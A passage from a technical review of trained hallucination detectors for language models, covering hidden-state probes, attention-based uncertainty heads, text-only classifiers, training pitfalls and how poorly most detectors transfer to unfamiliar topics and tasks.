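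Combining the methods helps little with such errors, since the methods all tend to miss the same ones. Fadeeva and colleagues give examples of claims that people judged false but to which CCP gave low uncertainty scores. On a scale where 1 is the most uncertain, "Van Gogh was a pastor" scored 0.141 and "Hawking showed an early aptitude for science" scored 0.185. A true claim about Heisenberg's appointment as director of the Max Planck Institute scored 1.0. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often this happens.

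Events after the model's training cause a similar problem. The name of a former office-holder may have been correct in every training document but be wrong today. Search-based checking can catch these errors if its sources are up to date.

### What works with text alone

The methods differ in what they need from the model:

| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities, perplexity | the probability of each token written |
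| Entropy, CCP | the probabilities of several alternatives at each position |
| Asking whether a claim is true | the probability of "True" in a second run |
| RAUQ | token probabilities and attention weights |
| Comparing claims with further answers, SelfCheckGPT, graph methods | text only |
| Semantic entropy from a question for each claim | text only |
| Asking the model to state its confidence | text only |

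Prompting the model to state its confidence needs the least compute of the text-only options. In the tests by Bouchard and colleagues, it ranked claims better than the question method but worse than comparing claims with further answers.

Some closed models return a few token probabilities with their text, but these aren't always useful. Fadeeva and colleagues could get only five alternatives per token from OpenAI's models, and they suggest this is one reason CCP's ROC-AUC was only 0.58 on GPT-3.5. Bouchard and colleagues compared the geometric mean of the token probabilities in each biography with the share of its claims that were correct. The correlation was 0.56 for GPT-4o mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but only 0.03 for each of the two Gemini models.

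The text-only methods still need access to the model that wrote the answer, because they use it to generate more text. For users with that access, Bouchard and colleagues recommend comparing each claim with about five further answers.

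## Detectors trained on labelled claims

Most trained detectors predict whether a claim is false using numbers the language model computed while generating it. They differ mainly in which numbers they use and how they combine them over the claim's tokens.

### Hidden states, attention and token ranks

SAPLMA, one of the first trained detectors, is a small neural network that classifies statements as true or false from a language model's hidden state at a single layer. Azaria and Mitchell introduced it in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), training it on the hidden states produced when a language model processed true and false statements. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), which retests the method, SAPLMA has three layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and outputs one number between 0 and 1. Azaria and Mitchell used two language models of 32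 layers each and trained a separate network on each of five layers, from the 16th to the last. They trained on five topics and tested on a sixth, so the network couldn't succeed just by recognising the topic.

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, used attention weights instead. They studied summaries and answers based on a supplied passage, and suspected that a model is more likely to invent details when it draws mostly on its own earlier words. For each attention head, the detector computes

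$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{A_{\text{prompt}}}{A_{\text{prompt}} + A_{\text{answer}}}$$

where $A_{\text{prompt}}$ is the head's average attention weight on a token of the prompt and $A_{\text{answer}}$ its average weight on a token of the answer so far. If these are 0.006 and 0.002, the ratio is 0.75. A linear classifier multiplies each head's ratio by a learned weight and adds up the results. Chuang and colleagues found that this simple detector worked as well as one that used all the hidden states.

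Factoscope (He and colleagues, 2024) tracks a token's rank across the layers. It applies the matrix $U$, which normally turns only the last hidden state into token scores, to the hidden states of earlier layers too, and uses 1 divided by the token's rank at each layer. If "1650" ranks 200th at one layer, fourth at a later one and first at the end, the values are 0.005, 0.25 and 1. Factoscope also uses the hidden states themselves, the highest scores at each layer, and the similarity between the top tokens of neighbouring layers. Shelmanov and colleagues note that it beat SAPLMA on the kind of data it was trained on but had trouble with other kinds.

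### The uncertainty head

Shelmanov and colleagues call their own detector an uncertainty head. It scores a claim $c$ as follows:

1. For each token $t$, it collects the weights that every attention head gave to the last few tokens, and the logarithms of the highest next-token probabilities. Together these form a vector $F(t)$. For Mistral 7B, the best setting looked back two tokens, so the 1,024 heads supply 2,048 numbers per token.
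2. A projection layer converts this vector to the size the next steps need: $f_t = \mathrm{Proj}(F(t))$.
3. If the token belongs to the claim, the detector adds a learned marker $E$:

$$f_{t,c} = f_t + E \cdot \mathbb{I}[t \in c]$$

4. A transformer with one or two layers processes all the tokens of the prompt and answer, and produces a new vector $h_{t,c}$ for each.
5. The detector averages these vectors over the claim's tokens, passes the average through a two-layer network, and applies the sigmoid function $\sigma$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

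$$u_c = \sigma\!\left(\mathrm{MLP}\!\left(\frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{t \in c} h_{t,c}\right)\right)$$

The marker lets the detector give different scores to claims from the same sentence. It marks "1650" and "appointed" for the claim about the year of Wren's professorship, and "appointed" and "Gresham College" for the claim about the college. The score for the year can still depend on unmarked words, because the small transformer mixes information from the whole answer. It has to process the answer again for each claim because the marker changes.

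Training minimises the binary cross-entropy

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[v \log u_c + (1-v)\log(1-u_c)\big]$$

where $v$ is 1 for a hallucinated claim and 0 for a correct one. A score of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the claim is false and 2.30 if it is true, so confident mistakes dominate the loss. The language model's own parameters stay fixed, and so does the text it writes.

On 100 new biographies by Mistral 7B, the head ranked claims better than the other trained detectors did, and every trained detector did better than the best untrained one.

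| Detector | PR-AUC | Base-rate-adjusted PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty head | 0.660 | 0.52 |
| Factoscope | 0.611 | 0.45 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.557 | 0.38 |
| SAPLMA | 0.536 | 0.35 |
| CCP (untrained) | 0.496 | 0.29 |

Each PR-AUC has a standard deviation of about 0.02. The older detectors were adapted to score claims. SAPLMA, for instance, scores each token, and the claim's score is the average. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test claims, so part of the trained detectors' lead over CCP may come from learning how GPT-4o labels claims.

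### What each input contributes

Shelmanov and colleagues also trained the same kind of head on different inputs, tuned each version separately, and compared them on validation biographies.

| Inputs | PR-AUC |
|---|---|
| Attention weights and token probabilities | 0.642 |
| Attention weights only | 0.617 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.609 |
| Attention weights, token probabilities and hidden states | 0.589 |
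| Factoscope's inputs | 0.588 |
| Hidden states only | 0.582 |

Adding hidden states to the best combination lowered the score from 0.642 to 0.589. Hidden states contain plenty of information, and the head could in principle have given them no weight, so it probably overfitted, learning details of its training biographies that didn't apply to new ones. In the training curves, heads that used hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the training data, while some that used attention showed no overfitting after ten.

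Lookback ratios performed almost as well as the raw attention weights, but they average out differences between individual tokens. *Detecting Contextual Hallucinations in Large Language Models with Frequency-Aware Attention* similarly criticises coarse summaries of attention and instead measures how quickly the weights change from one position to the next.

The transformer matters less than the inputs. With the best inputs, a linear classifier scored 0.556, an ordinary multi-layer network 0.626 and the transformer 0.642. Most of the gain over the linear classifier came from combining the inputs nonlinearly, and the transformer's further 0.016 could be due to chance.

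The detector also works as well without most of the attention heads. It scored 0.646 with the 128 heads whose weights correlated most strongly with the training labels, and 0.641 with all 1,024. Its score fell to 0.597 with 16 heads and 0.375 with one.

The uncertainty head added 4.9% to the running time and took 40 MB of memory. A version that used only hidden states added 8.7%. As with RAUQ, the overhead would be higher for a system that has to stop using FlashAttention.

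### The entity probe

Obeso and colleagues took a simpler approach that scores each token as the model writes it. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states, and theirs is linear:

$$p_i = \sigma\!\left(w^\top h_i^{(\ell)} + b\right)$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $\ell$, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The layer is about 95% of the way through the model, which is layer 30 in a 32-layer model. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens.

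A detector can also include a low-rank adapter, a set of small trainable matrices that modify the language model's weights in the layers before the probe. Training can then change the hidden states to make false entities easier to recognise.

The labels apply to whole entities, although often only one token is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, the error may lie entirely in the final "02". A loss that compared every token with the label would punish the probe for giving "born" a low score. Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two losses:

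$$L_{\text{probe}} = (1-\omega)\sum_{i} w_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i, p_i) \;+\; \omega \sum_{s}\mathrm{BCE}\big(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\big)$$

BCE is the binary cross-entropy for one item, $y_i$ is the label of token $i$, $y_s$ is the label of entity $s$, and $w_i$ is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 for all others. Suppose a false entity has three tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The token losses, before weighting, add up to 4.71, but the entity loss is only 0.11 because it uses only the highest score. If the entity is correct, the same 0.9 gives an entity loss of 2.30, so every token has to score low to keep the loss small. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1. The probe learns from every token at the start through the first sum, and the second sum then lets it concentrate on the most informative ones.

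The main training set has about 25,000 answers from five models, most of them long. The prompts cover science, medicine, history and other subjects, along with biographies, court cases and requests for citations. These are the results for long answers by Llama 3.3 70B:

| Detector | ROC-AUC | False entities caught when flagging 10% of correct ones |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with adapter | 0.90 | 72% |
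| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 30% |

The probes did about equally well on people, dates, organisations and other types of entity.

Sampling can probably do better than the semantic entropy result suggests. Obeso and colleagues adapted semantic entropy to long answers by cutting the text just before an entity, having the model continue it ten times, and measuring how much the continuations differed in meaning. If the text stops after "In", the continuations may differ only because many events in Wren's life could come next. Bouchard and colleagues got somewhat better results on biographies by comparing claims with additional complete answers, though they used different models and labels.

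Obeso and colleagues also asked the models directly whether a sentence from their own long answers contained a hallucination. The ROC-AUC was between 0.58 and 0.68, and training adapters to make the model answer "yes" or "no" correctly improved it only marginally. This suggests that the probe's advantage comes mainly from reading hidden states rather than from extra training.

### Side effects of an adapter

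A linear probe leaves the language model unchanged, but an adapter changes what it writes. To limit this, Obeso and colleagues add a penalty to the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{probe}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{reg}}$$

By default, $\lambda$ is 0.01 and $L_{\text{reg}}$ is the ordinary next-token prediction loss. The alternative for $L_{\text{reg}}$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far the adapted model's token probabilities differ from the original's. For Llama 3.1 8B, the detectors' ROC-AUC was compared with how often GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's, and with accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

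| Version | ROC-AUC | Answers preferred | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, model unchanged | 0.854 | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| Adapter, default penalty | 0.894 | 34.4% | 67.4% |
| Adapter, KL penalty with $\lambda$ = 0.5 | 0.890 | 52.8% | 71.2% |

The default, which produced the main results for adapters, clearly made the smaller model's answers worse. The KL penalty avoided this but lowered ROC-AUC by 0.004. Obeso and colleagues recommend it in practice.

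Obeso and colleagues used the detector to make models stop and decline to answer when any token's score passed a threshold. On short, difficult factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B normally attempted 76.1% and got 27.9% of those right. With a threshold of 0.5, it attempted 19.1% and got 50.4% of those right. For every 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from about 549 to 95, but correct answers also fell from about 212 to 96. The researchers consider this loss of correct answers too large for real use.

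### Nonlinear probes and neighbouring tokens

A linear probe scores a hidden state by taking a weighted sum of its entries. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) replaced the linear probe with a multi-layer network, which can also learn that two entries matter only in combination. They trained it on hidden states from Qwen2.5-7B, using the kind of entity labels that Obeso and colleagues produced.

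Their loss has four parts. The first, focal loss, is a version of cross-entropy that gives little weight to tokens the probe already scores correctly, so the many easy tokens don't outweigh the few false ones. The second scores whole entities with a soft version of the maximum. The third discourages high scores on many tokens at once, and the fourth limits changes to the language model when the probe is used with an adapter.

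| Test set | ROC-AUC, linear | ROC-AUC, nonlinear | Recall at 10% false positives, linear | Recall at 10% false positives, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.902 | 0.953 | 69% | 70% |
| LongFact, extended | 0.889 | 0.940 | 61% | 64% |
| HealthBench (medical) | 0.965 | 0.955 | 74% | 77% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.834 | 0.922 | 17% | 69% |

The nonlinear probe improves recall only slightly on long answers, and the linear probe has the higher ROC-AUC on the medical set. There are also reasons to doubt the figures. The paper's accuracy column matches its ROC-AUC column to four decimal places in every row, although the two measure different things. Token entropy scores at most 0.51 on every set and 0.31 on short answers, far below chance, whereas Obeso and colleagues found it useful on the same kinds of prompts. Removing focal loss lowered the nonlinear probe's ROC-AUC by 0.37,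 so the choice of loss can change the score by much more than the 0.05 gap between the two probes on LongFact. Shelmanov and colleagues provide better evidence for nonlinear detectors, because they gave every design the same inputs and tuned each one separately.

Both kinds of probe score each token's hidden state separately. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) argues that this wastes information, because a false token becomes part of the context for later tokens, so errors tend to come in runs. Its detector is a BiGRU, a network that reads the tokens forwards and backwards. It reached a ROC-AUC of 0.840, 11 points above classifiers that treat tokens independently. Reading backwards from a later token requires that token to have been written already, so such a detector is better suited to checking a finished answer than to flagging errors as the model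 writes.

### Classifiers that read only text

A trained detector can also work without the answering model's internal values. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to read a document and a claim, decide whether the document supports the claim, and explain the decision. A claim counts as hallucinated if the document contradicts it or can't be used to verify it.

They started with about 52,000 existing pairs of documents and claims with labels, and had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write an explanation and its own verdict for each. Three filters cut these to 28,000 examples:

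- The stronger model's verdict had to match the existing label.
- The explanation had to make the correct label more probable for the model they were about to train.
- The example, placed in the prompt, had to help that model with at least half of a varied set of test pairs.

After training on these examples, the model underwent reinforcement learning on further pairs, with rewards for correct verdicts, the right format, and explanations that enabled an untrained copy of Llama 3.1 8B to reach the correct verdict.

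Across 12 sets of test data, FaithLens had an average F1 score of 86.4, compared with 56.3 for Llama 3.1 8B before training and 80.7 for MiniCheck, an earlier specialised detector. Without the filters, the average was 81.2, despite nearly twice as many training examples. GPT-5.2 scored nearly the same as FaithLens, at 86.1, and did better on seven of the sets, with FaithLens ahead on four. Checking 1,200 examples cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. Splitting the claims further before checking them raised FaithLens's average by only 0.2 points.

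FaithLens works on text from any model, including closed ones. It could catch the wrong date for Wren's professorship however confident Mistral 7B was, provided the document gives the right date. It can't judge a claim without a document, and if the document is wrong, it will accept the error. The uncertainty head and the entity probe need no document, but they depend on the error leaving some trace in the model's internal numbers. FaithLens is also slower than a classifier of the same size that outputs only a label, because it writes out its reasoning before its verdict.

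### How training goes wrong

False claims are usually a minority, so a detector can match most of the labels while learning very little. GPT-4o labelled as correct 88.6% of the claims in the biographies that Shelmanov and colleagues collected from Gemma 2 9B, and a detector that called every claim correct would match the same share of labels. Shelmanov and colleagues therefore tried weighting false claims up to five times as heavily as true ones in the loss.

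Such weights distort the scores. If a claim has a true probability $p$ of being false and false claims have weight $k$, the score that minimises the loss is

$$u = \frac{kp}{kp + 1 - p}$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $k = 5$, this is 0.36. Such a score needs recalibrating on unweighted data before it can be read as a probability.

The imbalance is worse for single tokens, most of which belong to no entity, so Obeso and colleagues give entity tokens ten times the weight of other tokens. This weighting also limits the harm from labelling errors. Their labelling model overlooked about a fifth of the planted errors, and the words it overlooks count as correct background text. Because these words get the lower weight, flagging them adds little to the probe's training loss.

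The choice of prompts also affects the number of false claims. Easy prompts produce few errors, but Obeso and colleagues found that models often refused prompts about obscure court cases, and refusals are almost useless for training a detector. They therefore used landmark cases.

Detectors are harder to train for models that make few errors. Fan and colleagues report that only 1% of the GPT-5 family's claims on LongFact's prompts are false. If the same share of entities were false, and the labelling model kept the error rates measured on planted errors, only about 5% of its "hallucinated" labels would be right. A detector trained on those labels would mostly learn which true statements the labeller tends to reject. Training a detector for such a model would require a far more accurate labeller, and collecting more answers wouldn't fix the labels.

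Inserting artificial errors into text would supply more false claims, but it can teach a detector the wrong signals. In 2024, CH-Wang and colleagues trained detectors to mark false spans. Shelmanov and colleagues report that these detectors did worse when trained on artificial errors than on real answers labelled by humans.

A detector may also learn to recognise a claim's topic instead of signs that the claim is false. If most training claims about minor architects are false and most about famous painters are true, the detector can do well in training by recognising the profession. Hidden states make this easy because they encode the subject in detail. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested SAPLMA-style networks on reworded statements and concluded that the signals of truth in hidden states rely on superficial resemblance.

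Obeso and colleagues got good results from hidden states, while Shelmanov and colleagues found them the weakest input. The two teams never tested their detectors on the same data, but differences in training could explain the disagreement. Shelmanov and colleagues' uncertainty head has around 10 million parameters, enough to memorise its training material, and the 3,300 biographies it learned from had little variety to prevent this. Obeso and colleagues' linear probe has just one weight for each entry of a hidden state, and its training answers covered many subjects. For a developer with labels from only one subject, attention weights and token probabilities look like the safer choice. With labels from many subjects, a linear probe takes less compute and is easier to run.

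Almost all of this evidence comes from open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Shelmanov and colleagues used models of 7 to 9 billion, and Obeso and colleagues used four models of 7 to 24 billion and one of 70 billion. Newer studies haven't moved to larger models. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), for example, trains its detectors on answers from models of 1.1 to 7 billion. The linear probe's ROC-AUC was 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.85 on the 8-billion one, so there is no sign that detection gets worse with size within that range. Outsiders can't repeat the test on the leading closed models, which don't offer white-box access.

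## Testing on subjects the detector never saw

Researchers test how well a detector handles unfamiliar prompts by training it on one kind of prompt and testing it on another. They compare the result with the detector's in-domain score, to see how much accuracy it lost, and with the score of the best untrained detector on the same new prompts. If the untrained detector does just as well, the training labels did not improve detection on those prompts.

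A third comparison is with a detector trained on the new kind of prompt. Without it, a low score could mean either that the detector failed to transfer or that false claims on the new subject are hard for any detector to spot.

### How different the new prompts are

"Out-of-domain" covers changes of very different sizes. Suppose all the training prompts looked like "Tell me a bio of Christopher Wren".

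- The topic can change while the form stays the same, as in "Tell me about the landmark St Paul's Cathedral". The answer is still several paragraphs of names and dates.
- The form can change while the topic stays the same. "When did Wren become a professor?" calls for one short sentence, so the detector has much less text to work with.
- The task can change. The model might have to summarise a document about Wren, or work out the volume of a dome.
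- The kind of error can change. A wrong sum or a misread passage may affect the model's internal numbers differently from an invented date.

These changes often occur together. Moving from biographies to school mathematics involves all four, so a poor result on mathematics doesn't show which one caused it.

### From biographies to seven other topics

Shelmanov and colleagues changed the topic and kept almost everything else fixed. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus for lists of 100 famous cities, movies, inventions and so on, then had Mistral 7B write about each item. The table compares their uncertainty head, which reads attention weights and token probabilities, with SAPLMA, which reads hidden states, and with the best untrained method for each topic (token entropy for inventions and books, CCP for the rest).

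| Test topic | Base rate | Head, PR-AUC | Head, adjusted | SAPLMA, adjusted | Best untrained, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (in-domain) | 29.1% | 0.660 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Movies | 9.9% | 0.466 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Artworks | 26.4% | 0.561 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Inventions | 16.3% | 0.485 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Cities | 20.5% | 0.487 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Books | 11.0% | 0.395 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
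| Events | 11.3% | 0.369 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Landmarks | 11.7% | 0.340 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.09 |

The head's raw PR-AUC fell from 0.660 on biographies to between 0.340 and 0.561 on other topics. Some of that fall is due to lower base rates, because Mistral 7B made fewer errors on every other topic. Movies have a lower PR-AUC than cities but a higher score after adjusting for base rates. The adjusted scores outside biographies average 0.34, about two thirds of the adjusted score on biographies.

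Even that overstates how much the head lost by leaving its training domain. The best untrained score also fell, from 0.29 to an average of 0.15, though untrained methods had no training on biographies that could fail to transfer. The other topics may be harder. A smaller share of their claims is also false, which tends to lower the adjusted score a little and makes errors in GPT-4o's labels matter more. The head's lead over the best untrained method shrank only from 0.23 to 0.20.

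The same test gave a weaker result with Llama 3.1 8B. The head's adjusted score, calculated the same way, averaged 0.25, down from 0.43, and its lead fell from 0.16 to 0.09. It still had a higher PR-AUC than every untrained method on all seven topics, but the difference on events (0.163 against 0.140) could be chance. SAPLMA lost most of its advantage. It clearly beat the best untrained method on three topics, down from five with Mistral 7B, and was level or behind on the other four.

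Adding other topics to the training data made little difference. Shelmanov and colleagues added training answers on six of the seven topics, tested on the seventh, and repeated this for each topic. PR-AUC rose by 0.007 on average, and the largest gain was 0.018, on events. This was a weak test of variety because biographies still dominated the training data, with 3,300 answers compared with 700 for all seven topics combined.

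The head did less well on question-answering sets. On SciQ, a set of science questions, its PR-AUC was 0.359, compared with 0.314 for the best untrained method. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the figures were 0.420 and 0.408. On MedQUAD, a medical set, the head scored 0.555 and the best untrained method 0.561. Every method scored between 0.549 and 0.561 on MedQUAD. This may be because the base rate was about 55% and none of the methods could distinguish true claims from false ones, but the published table gives no base rates to confirm it.

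The seven topics are also closer to biographies than their names suggest. Every prompt begins "Tell me" and names something famous. The prompts for four topics also ask about people (a movie's cast, an invention's inventor, a book's author and an artwork's artist), so a large part of those answers may be short biographies. With Mistral 7B, the head did worst on landmarks and events, whose prompts don't ask about people. This pattern doesn't hold for Llama, where the head did best on cities, whose prompts don't ask about people either.

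Their comparison also omits untrained methods that use more than one answer. In tests by Bouchard and colleagues, comparing claims with several further answers to the same prompt was a stronger untrained approach, but nobody ran it on these topics. A trained head that beats CCP on books might not beat this approach with five extra answers.

### Where transfer failed

Dubanowska and colleagues were much more pessimistic. They concluded that detectors based on a model's internal states do no better than chance outside their training data. They trained several classifiers on RAGTruth, in which models answer questions, summarise news and describe businesses from supplied material, and tested them on SQuAD, a set of reading questions about Wikipedia passages. Each classifier gave one score to a whole answer. The simplest was a linear probe on the hidden state at the answer's last token.

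With Llama-2 7B, a linear probe trained on RAGTruth had a ROC-AUC of 0.80 on RAGTruth and 0.51 on SQuAD. On SQuAD, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.50 and SAPLMA scored 0.55. A probe trained on SQuAD scored 0.69 there, so the hidden states did contain usable information about errors, but the probe trained on RAGTruth had not learned to use it. A linear probe trained on SQuAD and tested on RAGTruth scored 0.45.

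The drop from 0.80 exaggerates how much linear probes lose on an unfamiliar task, because part of that score came from telling RAGTruth's three tasks apart. Within a single task, the probes scored only 0.56 to 0.60 at the layer that worked best for the whole dataset. When they were trained on one task and tested on another, they averaged 0.52.

A few of the results are better than chance. With Llama-3 8B, random forests trained on business descriptions and on summaries scored 0.63 and 0.61 on question answering, compared with 0.74 for one trained on question answering. On Llama-2 7B's business descriptions, SAPLMA scored 0.65 when trained on summaries and 0.53 when trained on business descriptions. That result is probably noise, because most of those descriptions contain a hallucination and the score therefore depends on a small number of correct ones. Dubanowska and colleagues say that their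 results don't rule out detectors that transfer, particularly for narrower definitions of hallucination.

The experiments in *Beyond In-Domain Detection* point the same way and include the comparison with untrained methods. They use six datasets: trivia, common sense, reading comprehension, conversational questions and two sets of mathematics problems. Each trained detector learned from one dataset and faced the other five. These are average ROC-AUCs over all six choices of training set, for Llama 3.1 8B:

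| Detector | Training | ROC-AUC on the other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy probe | labels or scores from one dataset | 0.53 |
| SAPLMA | labels from one dataset | 0.58 |
| Perplexity | none | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | none | 0.67 |
| InterrogateLLM, the best untrained method | none | 0.70 |

Ordinary trained detectors did worse than even perplexity. The training set also affected the results, with SAPLMA averaging 0.64 when trained on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, and 0.51 when trained on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test.

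Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, looked at individual neurons, the units in the part of each layer that processes every token separately. Earlier research had found that fewer than 0.1% of these neurons were enough to predict wrong answers to general-knowledge questions. Vaddi and Vaddi measured each neuron's contribution as

$$c_j = a_j \,\lVert w_j \rVert$$

where $a_j$ is the neuron's activation and $w_j$ is the vector through which it feeds into the hidden state. They fitted a classifier that sets most of its weights to zero, which leaves a small set of "hallucination neurons". They did this for five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in six domains, with 1,000 questions in each, and tested every classifier on every domain.

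The average ROC-AUC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. The gap ranged from 0.16 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.29 for Phi-3.5-mini. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination has no single neural signature and that each domain needs its own detector.

That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports, because "hallucination" here means any wrong answer to a benchmark question. In the financial questions, the model judges whether a sentence is positive or negative about a company. In the moral ones it judges whether an action is wrong, and in the code ones whether a program has a security flaw. A model that misjudges the tone of a sentence hasn't invented anything. A trivia detector's failure on these tasks therefore gives little evidence of whether it would work on trivia about another subject.

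The form of the answers may explain some of the pattern. Transfer was best between law and science, at 0.70 in one direction and 0.72 in the other. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both need structured logical reasoning, but both sets are also multiple choice. (Shared form isn't sufficient, since the moral and code questions are both two-way choices and there was hardly any transfer between them. The classifiers barely worked on code at all, with an in-domain average of 0.585.)

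Some classifiers scored far below chance when tested on a new subject. On one model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.21 on moral questions. Vaddi and Vaddi take this to mean that the same neurons signal errors in one domain and correct answers in another. A simpler explanation is possible for questions with two possible answers. If most of a model's errors on code are "yes" answers, a detector can do well by recognising "yes", and it will then do worse than guessing on a task where most errors are "no" answers. The small samples also make the results less certain, as one model's moral test had only 26 items.

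Two of their other results also give reason not to read much into which neurons the classifier picks. When they retrained a classifier on the same domain with a different random seed, on average fewer than half of the neurons picked by either version were picked by both. And when they switched off the selected neurons, the rate of wrong answers changed by only about 0.2 percentage points. The neurons are markers of error in a particular dataset, but there is little evidence that they cause the errors.

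Detectors that read only text can fail in the same way. One text classifier had an F1 score of 0.915 on HaluEval, where a language model wrote the false answers, and 0.52 on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. F1 depends on the base rate and the threshold as well as the ranking, so we can't tell from these two scores how much of the drop comes from worse ranking.

### Partial successes

Simhi and colleagues found that detectors transfer well when only the wording around a question changes. They trained linear probes to recognise the errors that models made, when the prompt changed, on questions whose answers they knew. Probes trained on one type of prompt and tested on another came within 5 percentage points of probes trained and tested on the same type. Only 29% to 47% of the errors overlapped between any two types of prompt, so the probes weren't just memorising which questions went wrong.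 But the questions all came from the same trivia collections, and the answers were only a few tokens long. The result shows that a detector can still work with a new system prompt, but not whether it works on new subjects.

Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, tried to improve transfer by reading every layer at once. Their detector, CLAP, feeds one token's hidden states at successive layers, as a sequence, to a small transformer that learns which layers to use. They built twenty pairs of training and test sets from two collections of trivia-style questions and three sets of simple facts: the country a city is in, a player's date of birth and the cast of a film.

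Averaged over the twenty pairs, CLAP's ROC-AUC was 0.9% to 6.3% higher than that of a probe on the last layer, depending on the language model. These gains are relative, so a 5% gain on a score of 0.55 would raise it to just under 0.58. Suresh and colleagues also give absolute scores for two of the pairs, using Llama 7B. CLAP trained on TriviaQA scored 0.82 on new TriviaQA questions and 0.57 on the city questions. When trained on Natural Questions, it scored 0.87 in-domain and 0.56 on the city questions.

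CLAP's reported gain over semantic entropy probes is larger, at 45% for Llama 7B, but unless CLAP averaged above roughly 0.73, a gain of that size means the probes did worse than guessing. CLAP transfers somewhat better than most simpler probes but, judging by those two pairs, still transfers badly.

SpikeScore, the method proposed in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, did much better. It starts from the idea that a model which has given a false answer will contradict itself when someone keeps asking about it. The program puts follow-up questions to the model until there are 20 answers in all, and SAPLMA scores each one. If $S_k$ is the score of the $k$th answer, then

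$$\text{SpikeScore} = \max_k \left| S_{k+1} - 2S_k + S_{k-1} \right|$$

This value is large when the score jumps up and straight back down. Three successive scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 give 1.3, while 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.1. Adding the same amount to every score in a conversation doesn't change the result. That may be why the formula transfers to unfamiliar subjects, where SAPLMA might score all 20 answers too high by the same amount.

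On Llama 3.1 8B, SpikeScore averaged 0.79 across datasets, compared with 0.58 for SAPLMA on its own and 0.70 for the best untrained method. ICR Probe, a trained detector designed for transfer, averaged 0.74. On Llama 3.2 3B, SpikeScore and ICR Probe both averaged 0.75.

The paper also derives a lower bound on how well SpikeScore separates false answers from true ones. In the test data, the average score for false answers was more than twice the average for true ones, and its standard deviation was at most 2.5 times as large. The standard deviation for true answers was at most 20% of their average. Set the average for true answers to 1. The difference between a random false answer and a random true one then has a mean of at least 1 and a variance of at most $0.2^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.29$. By Cantelli's inequality, the chance that the false answer scores higher is at least

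$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.29} \approx 0.775$$

This chance is the ROC-AUC. The bound depends on the three measured patterns holding, so it isn't guaranteed for a subject where nobody has measured them.

Most of SpikeScore's advantage seems to come from the conversation rather than the labels, since replacing SAPLMA with an untrained score still gave an average of 0.76. The method takes a lot of computation, because performance levels off only after 15 to 20 turns. It also scores the first answer as a whole, so checking a biography with 25 claims would require a separate conversation about each one. At 19 further answers per claim, that is 475 in total.

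Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on long answers transferred well to short trivia answers, but probes trained on short answers did worse on long text than those trained on long answers. Training on long answers exposes a probe to true and false entities in the same paragraph, on many subjects. A trivia answer contains only one entity, so it offers no such contrast. This is a good reason to collect long answers even if the product will mostly give short ones.

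Their probes also recognised wrong answers to mathematics problems, although the training labels covered only entities. Both the task and the kind of error were new, and this is the most encouraging result of its type. It suggests that the probes detect something more general than invented names, perhaps the model's uncertainty. The training prompts were unusually varied, unlike those in any of the studies with near-chance results.

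### Why the results differ

The table sets the main results side by side. The scores for Shelmanov and colleagues are adjusted PR-AUCs, and the others are ROC-AUCs.

| Study | What changed | Unit scored | In-domain | New prompts | Best untrained, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelmanov and colleagues, Mistral 7B | topic | claim | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Suresh and colleagues, TriviaQA to cities | topic and variety of questions | short answer | 0.82 | 0.57 | – |
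| Dubanowska and colleagues, question answering to SQuAD | source of the questions, labelling | whole answer | 0.57 | 0.51 | – |
| *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, SAPLMA | task | whole answer | – | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | task and kind of error | whole answer | 0.78 | 0.56 | – |

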